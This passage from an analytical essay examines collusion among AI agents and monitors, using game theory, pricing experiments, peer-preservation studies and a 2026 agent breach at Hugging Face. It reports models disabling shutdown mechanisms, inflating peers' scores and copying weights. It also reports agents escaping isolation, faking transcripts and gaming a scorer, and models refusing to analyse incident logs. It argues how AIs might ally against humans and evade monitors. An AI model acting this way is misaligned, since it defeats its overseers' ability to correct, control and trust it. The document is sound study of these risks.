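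This is a problem for proposals such as Brin's, although his rewards for reporting misconduct might remove the incentive to leave the work to others. None of these games tested such a reward or included fraud or violence, which agents might be more willing to punish than a small contribution.

### Punishment and prevention in a simulated town

Emergence World is a simulated town where agents can steal, attack one another and burn down buildings. In its first season, the town had laws but no enforcement. All ten agents died in a town of Grok models and in a town of GPT-5-mini models, while all ten survived in a town of Gemini models, though it was violent. Three of ten agents survived in a town that mixed several companies' models. Diversity alone evidently did not keep the mixed town safe, but each kind of town ran only once.

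Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town and added enforcement, using only Grok agents because Grok's town had been the most violent. They ran it 79 times across four studies. In some runs, software checked each action against fixed rules and blocked crimes before they took effect. It blocked 341 crimes in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded.

In other runs, agents could report crimes, and the system punished the offender if it found proof. When every action left a signed record, the system could prove 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. Punishment did not change the offenders' behaviour. In one study, half of the punished agents' next crimes came within an hour of game time. Offenders took revenge on the agents that reported them. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study,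 so the result may reflect that agent's behaviour more than the effect of punishment in general.

The last study divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the central system that enforced the rules. The system prevented all crime when its host was honest, but a dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 false accusations they made against innocent agents. When every organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record system they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and reported every run. The agents had no way to attack the record system itself.

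A corrupt enforcer is also a danger in games with a single punisher. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of corruption, uses a public goods game in which a leader can fine every other player but nobody can fine the leader. In the simulated town, the agents had ways to resist the dishonest host but did not use them. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed expelling the agents of the organisation that cheated.

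## Whether AI systems set to check one another collude

Two AI monitors can both pass a forged invoice because they share a blind spot, or because they collude, meaning that both notice the forgery and let it through anyway. A company can measure accidental misses by planting known frauds, but it may learn little about collusion if the monitors can tell a planted fraud from a real one. Researchers disagree about whether AIs will tend to collude as they become more capable, and about how far designers can prevent it.

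### Why capable AIs might side with one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, doubts that people can control AIs by setting them against each other. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, with different goals. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another and not with people, because they could trust one another's promises. People cannot reliably predict what a superintelligence will do from its code, but another superintelligence might be able to.

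In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with a hidden goal of making staples designs tiny machines, and an AI with a hidden goal of making paperclips checks the designs for danger. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The designer can make this offer without any information about the checker's goal. Yudkowsky adds that AIs of human-level intelligence could not make this kind of deal.

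AI agents with unrelated goals could still gain by colluding at people's expense, although Zenil's group hopes that such agents will keep one another in check. Suppose two AIs each value control of the world's resources at 1, half of them at 0.5, and being shut down at 0. If they escape human control together and split the resources, each gets 0.5, however little their goals have in common. A deal could benefit both unless each counted the other's gain as its own loss.

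*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs can read one another's code. It compares people to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other, but the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. They find out about the tribe's offers, use them as bargaining chips, make counter-offers that the tribe never hears, and eventually cooperate against it. AIs that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one would have the same advantage. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, and an AI assigned to look for these might find an argument for joining the conspiracy.

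A reader of the essay objected that AIs with random goals would compete for power, while AIs at least partly aligned with people would have a natural basis for an alliance. People could also reward any AI that exposed the others, but the AI would have to believe the offer and prefer it to what the other AIs offered.

The comparison with colonisers also leaves out an important advantage. The tribe had no influence over what the two nations remembered or how they communicated, but developers can decide both for their AIs, at least while the developers remain in control.

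### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler's reply depends on this control over design. He set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later republished it with comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He would divide a large task among many AI systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and further AIs would monitor the work and report to people.

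A conspiracy among AI systems that check one another would fail if even one critic exposed it. Suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of joining a conspiracy. All ten will join only 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder. AI agents now in use often meet the conditions that make it easier:

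| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | AI agents now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Mixed. Groups can be large, but many copies of one model may behave like a single system |
| A conspiracy that works even if some refuse to join | A conspiracy that fails if anyone refuses | Depends on whether someone acts on reports. In Google DeepMind's cheating experiment, nobody was reading them as they came in |
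| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and opposed objectives | Often similar. Many agents share a base model, and models from different makers share many errors |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels | Often free. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents even built their own message board |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can hardly observe | Mostly repeated. Agents work over many steps and often keep notes |
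| Systems that all know these circumstances | Systems that lack this knowledge | Mixed. Models learn from public writing about AI oversight, but a company need not tell a monitor which other monitors it uses |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the second column are practical and often desirable for other reasons. For example, critics that differ from one another find more mistakes, and a fixed model that handles each problem separately gives more stable results. But agents that work on long projects are more useful if they can remember earlier work and talk to one another, so companies have a reason to give up some of this protection against collusion.

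Monitors can be built differently from the agents they watch. The imagined company's monitors could check each payment with no memory of earlier ones and exchange messages only with the investigators. This would make collusion harder, but the monitors would need ordinary software to give them the week's total so that they could catch a fraud split into small payments.

Drexler claims only that some designs prevent collusion, so one design's failure does not refute the claim. A company still has to find out whether its own design works.

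### Two monitors and one fraud

Suppose two monitors notice that the invoice agent is paying a fraudster. Each can report this or stay silent. They gain or lose points, which stand for whatever their training has led them to pursue, such as computing time. If both stay silent, each gains 3 points, perhaps because the invoice agent gives them part of its computing budget. The company gives 4 points for a report, which the monitors split if both report. A monitor that stays silent while the other reports loses 2 points.

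| | Second monitor stays silent | Second monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor stays silent | Each gains 3 | First loses 2, second gains 4 |
| First monitor reports | First gains 4, second loses 2 | Each gains 2 |

If the monitors interact only once and each tries only to maximize its own points, each does better by reporting. Reporting earns a monitor 4 points instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 2 instead of −2 if the other reports. The company therefore catches the fraud, even though both monitors would have scored higher if neither had reported.

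Repetition can reverse this. Suppose that after each fraud there is a chance *δ* that the same two monitors will face another, and that each monitor stays silent until the other reports, then reports every time. Silence is stable if the points a monitor can expect from staying silent are at least as many as it would get by reporting now and in every later round:

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

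Two monitors that interact repeatedly can keep silent about each other when *δ*, the weight each gives the next round's payoff relative to the current one's, is at least 1/2. If *δ* is 0.9, continued silence is worth 30 points and reporting is worth 22. Repetition doesn't guarantee silence, since a pair that always reports is stable too. Silence is stable only if each monitor can find out what the other did.

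Copies might stay silent even in a single round. A monitor that recognises the other as a copy may expect it to make the same choice, which leaves only mutual silence (3 points each) and mutual reporting (2 each). If it thinks the other will match its choice with probability *q*, the expected value is 5*q* − 2 for silence and 4 − 2*q* for reporting, so silence looks better when *q* is above 6/7, or about 86%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, because the monitor's choice doesn't cause the copy's, but the company only needs to know whether the monitors reason this way.

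A shared goal can have the same effect. Suppose both monitors value keeping the invoice agent running at 2 points. If both stay silent, each now gets 5 points, while a monitor that reports alone still gets 4, so neither gains by reporting alone.

The company could raise the reward to 8 points. Mutual reporting would then give each monitor 4 points, more than the 3 from silence, so monitors without a shared goal would report even if they were copies or expected to meet again. Monitors that both valued the invoice agent's survival would also report if they met only once and reasoned separately, since reporting alone would earn 8 points instead of 5. But mutual silence would still earn them 5 points each, compared with 4 for mutual reporting, so copies could still collude, as could monitors with at least a 75% chance of meeting again.

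A large reward also encourages false accusations. If the company pays *r* points for each report its investigators accept and deducts *c* points for each one they reject, a report pays whenever its chance of acceptance is greater than

*c* / (*r* + *c*)

With a reward of 8 and no penalty, a monitor can expect to gain by reporting anyone. With a penalty of 2, it can expect to gain only if it is more than 20% sure of its accusation, and a penalty of 8 raises that threshold to 50%. The higher penalty would stop many baseless reports, but it would also deter a monitor that is 40% sure of a fraud, even though the company would probably want to know. The formula also applies to accusations the monitor knows are false. With a penalty of 2, the monitor can expect to gain by lying if the chance that investigators will believe it is above 20%, and a second monitor that supports the accusation may raise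 that chance. Brin's proposal to reward AIs for reporting one another therefore depends heavily on good investigators.

Real monitors are also harder to reward than those in the game. A reward given after release may have no effect on a model whose parameters are already fixed. Developers then have to use the reward to shape the model during training, and the model may learn to pursue something other than what they intended.

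### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

Two firms that sell similar products face much the same choice as the two monitors. Each can win customers by cutting its price, but both earn more if neither does. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, knew nothing about the market beforehand and had no instructions to collude.

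Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices that both firms had charged in the previous period. It kept a table that estimated how much profit each price would eventually bring in each situation. After every period, it updated one entry using a method called Q-learning:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the pair of previous prices, *a* is the price the algorithm chose, *π* is the profit it made, and *s*′ is the new pair of prices. The last term is the best value in the table for *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how quickly new results replace old estimates, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables.

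Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain:

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A *Δ* of 0 means full competition, and a *Δ* of 1 means that the firms earn as much as they would under a single owner. Across the main experiments, *Δ* ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. The algorithms had also learned to punish price cuts. If one firm lowered its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high level.

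High prices could also have resulted from poor learning, so the researchers tested the algorithms in conditions where collusion should not work. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the researchers gave future profits less weight by lowering *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Even competitive behaviour could produce a gain of about 12%, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive one. Adding firms also reduced collusion, but it remained substantial with three or four.

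The main weakness of the experiment is how slowly the algorithms learned. In a typical setup, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices once an hour. However, the simulated prices started to rise much earlier.

### Language models that avoided price wars

Language models don't need this long training, because their pretraining already covers a great deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market, where they set prices for 300 periods. Each agent could see the prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself written plans for the next period. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was an AI.

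The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability. The other told them to consider risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A company could therefore make its agents collude more by choosing a harmless-looking phrase.

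To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues returned the simulations to an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that changing the written plan changes the behaviour. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war by name, so avoiding price wars may explain only part of the result. The researchers call it a contributing factor.

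The August 2026 version reports similar results with GPT-5.2 and with firms that use different pricing algorithms. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which language models with lasting memory divided up markets without communicating, each specialising in certain products. It also cites research in which online platforms and sellers, which have different roles, independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

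These experiments support some of Drexler's conditions better than others. Removing memory nearly eliminated collusion between Calvano's algorithms, which supports Drexler's preference for single decisions. Restricting communication helped much less, because the agents could coordinate by watching prices. Monitors that can see one another's reports might therefore learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. Fish's result with different algorithms suggests that diversity alone may not prevent collusion either.

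The pricing agents were also following their owners' instructions to make money, and the harm fell on customers. Monitors that hid a fraud would be acting against their own owner. Price collusion shows that rivals can learn to cooperate against a third party, but it is little evidence of whether a monitor would disobey its instructions to protect another AI.

### Models that protected other models

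Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this more directly in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which covers eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. In each experiment, a "critic" model at a fictional company, OpenBrain, had to evaluate another model or manage its parameter files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The critic could learn about its past dealings with the other model, but nobody told it to protect that model.

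*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models, acting as critics, sometimes protected a peer model by raising its failing scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its parameters to another server. Some did this only when they thought nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with a peer that had been cooperative in the past, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's parameters in up to 97% of trials. These rates are among the highest, and protection was weaker when the peer had been uncooperative.

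A peer's presence also made most models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it did not.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly refused tasks that would shut down its peer, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secretly altered score, because the company knows it needs another evaluator.

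The experiments were artificial, and the models may have been playing a role. Google DeepMind had reported a few weeks earlier that models' schemes to preserve themselves almost disappeared without prompts that stressed the importance of a goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz research, told Kahn that her team's prompts had no such language. The team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's parameters when running in software that companies use for real agents.

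Song's team does not know why the models do this. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". An experiment would have to replace the AI peer with a person to distinguish between these explanations.

A later replication repeated the main tests on five of the models and again found that critics protected their peers, especially cooperative ones. When four models were then told that a low score would get a human employee fired, they protected the employee about as much as they had protected an AI. This makes loyalty to other AIs an unlikely explanation. The models may instead avoid harming anyone they have to judge, which would still make them unreliable monitors.

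The replication also showed that the exact rates are unstable. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and when Song's team ran that model again, the team's results also differed from its earlier ones. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less than smaller ones, though not at every step up in size. The replication added a newer model, Kimi K3, which also protected its peers. Neither study included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

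Kimi K2.5's written reasoning suggests that its behaviour was more than a mistake. In 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, it recognised a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. A company that reads its monitors' reasoning might therefore catch some of this behaviour, at least while models write their reasons down.

In these experiments, AIs protected peers that had promised nothing in return. The critic resembled the reporting-game monitor that values keeping the invoice agent running. Two such monitors could both stay silent without making a deal. But AIs don't always protect one another. In Google DeepMind's cheating experiment, some agents reported others running on the same model.

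The results suggest simple precautions. A company could hide the agent's identity and history from the monitor, and could have the monitor check only whether a payment matches an order, leaving the decision about suspension to other software or a person. A capable monitor might still guess the consequences of its answer. The company could also make those consequences milder by using a temporary suspension followed by an investigation, which would provide the kind of appeal that Claude Haiku 4.5's responses favored for its peer. Monitors might resist this less than a permanent shutdown, but the experiments did not test that.

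## What happened among AI agents in use in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the models in the peer-protection experiments, which worked at a fictional company, these agents broke into someone else's real computers. Investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could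 remove non-public information from the report.

### How the attack developed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent passes by retrieving secret data called a flag, and each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw to get it. The test's designers estimate that the flag can't be retrieved that way for 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment.

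However, all the agents could download software from one shared server, and they found a way to leave messages for one another on it. Agents in earlier training runs had done the same.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent left a note on the server asking for a file, and others found such notes and added their own | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly by using information from their messages | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
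| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the server fail | Staff replaced the server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | |
| 10–11 July | One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials, and about 700 agents joined the attack | |
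| 12–13 July | Many agents stopped running at once, for unknown reasons | Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| 16–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI received an alarm on 19 July, found the connection the next day and made it public on 21 July |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some private data.

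Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who followed it up traced the activity to agents that were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. An automatic pause would have delayed the test but given people time to find out what the agents were doing.

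### Why the agents attacked

The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an AI would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flags would have earned full marks. The agents spent days trying to fool the supposed monitor, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

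METR had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
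| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These agents cheated even when they expected an AI to check their work, and that expectation gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of some actions, although all the fakes METR found were small tests. A monitor that relies on records the agents can alter could therefore miss a lot.

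The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A monitor reading this reasoning in real time would have had plenty of warning. OpenAI's plans since the incident include more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

### How the agents restrained one another

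METR used an AI to search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which went ahead. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify but did not look for another way to report. Some agents treated the message board as the proper authority. One of them saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment, thereby reporting a consequence of the attack to the attackers.

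A few agents held back. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third, which had gained access to an email account, asked the board whether to write to a researcher to request data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on the investigation, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking.

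The agents mostly used vetoes to keep others from interfering with their shared projects, marking messages with words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. The vetoes worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky action and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

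These agents developed rules and ways to enforce them without a central controller, as supporters of ecosystems hope, but the rules helped them cheat.

Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to keep their promises. METR noticed no free-riding, unlike in the public goods games. Hundreds of agents showed some willingness to make sacrifices for fellow agents, but not for the people whose computers they were attacking.

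### Limits of the evidence on unprompted policing

If the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had acted independently, finding no report to a human would suggest that fewer than about one agent in 400 would report. But roughly 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, and they all read the same board, so their behavior was closer to a single group choice than to 1,200 separate choices. Diffusion of responsibility may also have contributed, since each agent could see hundreds of others carrying on.

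OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training happened while the earlier message boards existed, so the model may have learned to look for them. The remaining 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and also joined in. This is slight evidence that a second model does not automatically act as a check, but both models came from the same company.

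Nobody had assigned any of the agents to watch the others, told them how to report a problem or given them the power to stop an attack. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on similar agents to police one another unprompted, but very weak evidence about AIs assigned to regulate others. OpenAI had such safeguards but had turned them off for the test. METR thinks the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

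In Google DeepMind's cheating experiment, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents objected. The model, the instructions and the opportunities to report all differed between the two cases, so it is hard to tell why many more agents objected in one than in the other, and a company cannot assume that any of its agents will object.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, cannot settle the matter either, because people could steer what their agents posted. If one agent criticised another's behaviour, its owner might have told it to.

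### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

AI worked well for Hugging Face at first. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that separates real warnings from noise in its security data helped reveal the intrusion. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

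Investigators at Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried to use leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", but did not name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The future is AI vs. AI*, name Mythos. All are Anthropic models.

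This false alarm resembled autoimmunity in that a defence against hackers acted against people who were trying to stop them. The safeguards had information about what the text contained but little about who had sent it or why. Detecting attack commands more accurately would not have helped, because the logs did contain them.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that this choice drew more attention than the attack. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

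Having a choice of suppliers helped Hugging Face because it could run GLM-5.2 without another company's restrictions. This is not the benefit that advocates of diversity usually cite, and it did not depend on GLM-5.2 being more accurate than the American models or making different mistakes. An attacker can download the same model and benefit in the same way, and Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other companies to choose and test, before an emergency, a model that they can run themselves.

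METR ran into the same obstacle when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI got around this by giving the investigators a version without the hacking classifiers. Like an immune checkpoint, this held back the defence for an approved user and left it in place for everyone else. However, METR was working in OpenAI's offices by agreement, and a company under attack may not have time to convince a supplier that it is the victim.

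### Using AI to audit AI

METR could not have read the transcripts without AI, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. People read selected passages, most of which AI had chosen.

The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a lot of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem,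 partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

METR checked some of the work against independent evidence. It picked 100 messages at random and had an AI look for the agent that wrote each one. An early version of this test suggested that the transcripts OpenAI had first supplied covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the test, estimated that they covered roughly 30%, and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. With the larger set, the AI traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them and linked six more to a likely author. METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and its own estimates were within a few minutes of them.

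These checks were good at revealing missing data, but they would not reveal whether an AI reader had deliberately played down what it read. METR had reason to worry about this, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have. Having another company's model reread a sample would have been a useful but imperfect comparison.

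Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models detect misbehaviour by AI. They gave five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, transcripts from an earlier METR project, in which people had already labelled the misbehaviour. With the auditors set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and about 80% of sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to do it, so the auditors might do better or worse on models that do it unprompted.

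Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. Their figures show why. Suppose that an auditor catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If a share *p* of all transcripts is bad, the share it flags is

*f* = 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (*f* − 0.05) / 0.75

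Suppose the auditor has the same error rates as in the test, missing a fifth of bad transcripts and flagging 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 12.5% of all transcripts, then about 10% are bad, even though more than a third of its flags are wrong. But if only one transcript in a thousand is bad, it flags 5.075% of them, which is nearly impossible to tell apart from the 5% it would flag if all were harmless.

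METR's search for agents that thought of warning a human returned only ten hits, few enough to check individually, and some turned out to be false. Its main weakness is that it may have missed cases. Even if it missed half of them, only about a dozen agents would have considered a warning, or roughly 1% of those on the board. It is harder to be sure that no agent sent a warning.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they left it unchanged to keep their results comparable with METR's. An automated audit could therefore lose an auditor because a safeguard misclassifies the evidence as a request to misbehave. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models judge other models from the same company fairly.

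### Monitoring platforms on the market

Companies are now selling or giving away regulatory AI for general use. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, announced an open-source platform that monitors AI agents and can quarantine them. More than 100 other companies were involved. Bomey and Sabin's article links the announcement to news that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of troubling AI security incidents, although the public had heard of only dozens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that "we all need to hope that it's an engineering problem".

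Bomey and Sabin report that Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have also introduced cybersecurity models, and that Palo Alto Networks has a service that uses several models to find security flaws and recommend repairs. The industry has also proposed a framework for reporting incidents and preserving agents' records, like the flight recorder on an aircraft. The faked records in the Hugging Face incident suggest that such a recorder should be kept where agents cannot reach it.

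The article on Nvidia's platform doesn't report how many harmful agents it catches or how many harmless ones it quarantines, and it describes no wrongful quarantine. Suppose the imagined company used a monitor with the error rates that Hall and Thompson measured for sandbagging to judge one transcript a day from each of its thousand agents. If one agent a day were harmful, the monitor would usually catch it, but it would also quarantine about 50 harmless agents a day, so only about one quarantine in 60 would be justified. The company could use such a monitor to choose which agents to investigate, but not to stop agents automatically.

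Monitoring also costs money to run. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst quoted by Bomey and Sabin, points out that each security model running alongside a company's agents needs extra computing power. Some security teams already struggle to choose among the available products. A free, widely supported platform would make the choice easier, but many companies would then rely on the same monitor. As with the CrowdStrike outage, one faulty update could stop agents at all of them at once, unless each company could delay updates and restart its own agents.

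## Rivalry and auditing in human institutions

Developers run most of today's regulatory AIs themselves, so the same company usually controls both the regulatory AI and the model it monitors. Governments, banks and factories had similar conflicts of interest long before AI. Two remedies people have used are letting rivals expose one another and having someone check the auditors.

### Brin's case for rivalry

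In his 2023 WIRED essay, David Brin argues from history that competition with rivals who can hold them to account is the only method that has ever curbed bad behaviour by the powerful, from thieves to kings. He calls this reciprocal accountability, and it operates in markets, science, democracy, courts and sports, all of which have rules against cheating and set people of similar skill against one another. Someone who can't follow the other side's legal argument hires a lawyer who can. Brin wants AIs to do the same for people, who will soon be too slow to catch other AIs cheating.

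Brin thinks most plans for AI repeat a failed form of human society. AIs owned by a few companies or states resemble feudalism, AIs that copy themselves without limit resemble chaos, and a single merged AI resembles despotism. None of these arrangements contains separate individuals with reputations to lose. Brin wants each highly capable AI to have a hardware-based identity called a "Soul Kernel", a small part of its program kept in one known machine while the rest runs anywhere. Others could query the kernel, much as a police officer checks a driving licence. An AI that lost its kernel, perhaps after a court case, would have to find another trusted host or offer a revised version of itself. Weaker AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them.

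Brin has since put more emphasis on evolution. In his notes to *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he writes that accountability among AIs can work only if people copy nature's methods of "individuation and selective reproduction". In a May update to the book, *AIlien Minds* (2026), he objects that confining AIs to isolated machines gives them an incentive to escape. He argues that some eventually will, and that all later AIs will descend from them. The same reasoning counts against his scheme, because if an AI can do better by faking its registration, selection will favour fakers unless the other AIs catch them often enough.

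Agreement, as well as rivalry, has restrained people with dangerous tools, as one of Brin's own examples shows. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a book excerpt in Metro Silicon Valley, describes how nearly all the major laboratories working on recombinant DNA agreed to pause in 1975. They spent about six months working out safety procedures, which Brin thinks worked for almost half a century. He argues that this succeeded because the laboratories were few, known and open with one another, and that AI developers are not. He is probably right that a pause would be much harder to arrange now.

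### Equality, identity and a referee

Rivalry works only if no AI can overpower the rest. Brin asks for rough equality, but rewarding whistle-blowers with memory or processing power would undermine it. If each successful report earned an AI 5% more computing power, an AI with 50 successes would have more than 11 times as much as it started with, and the others might be unable to restrain it. Selective reproduction, which copies the most successful AIs, makes the population more alike, so its members become more likely to miss the same things. Paying money to an AI's owner instead would avoid some of these problems. Tomašev and colleagues also propose taxing agents or groups that accumulate excessive computing power.

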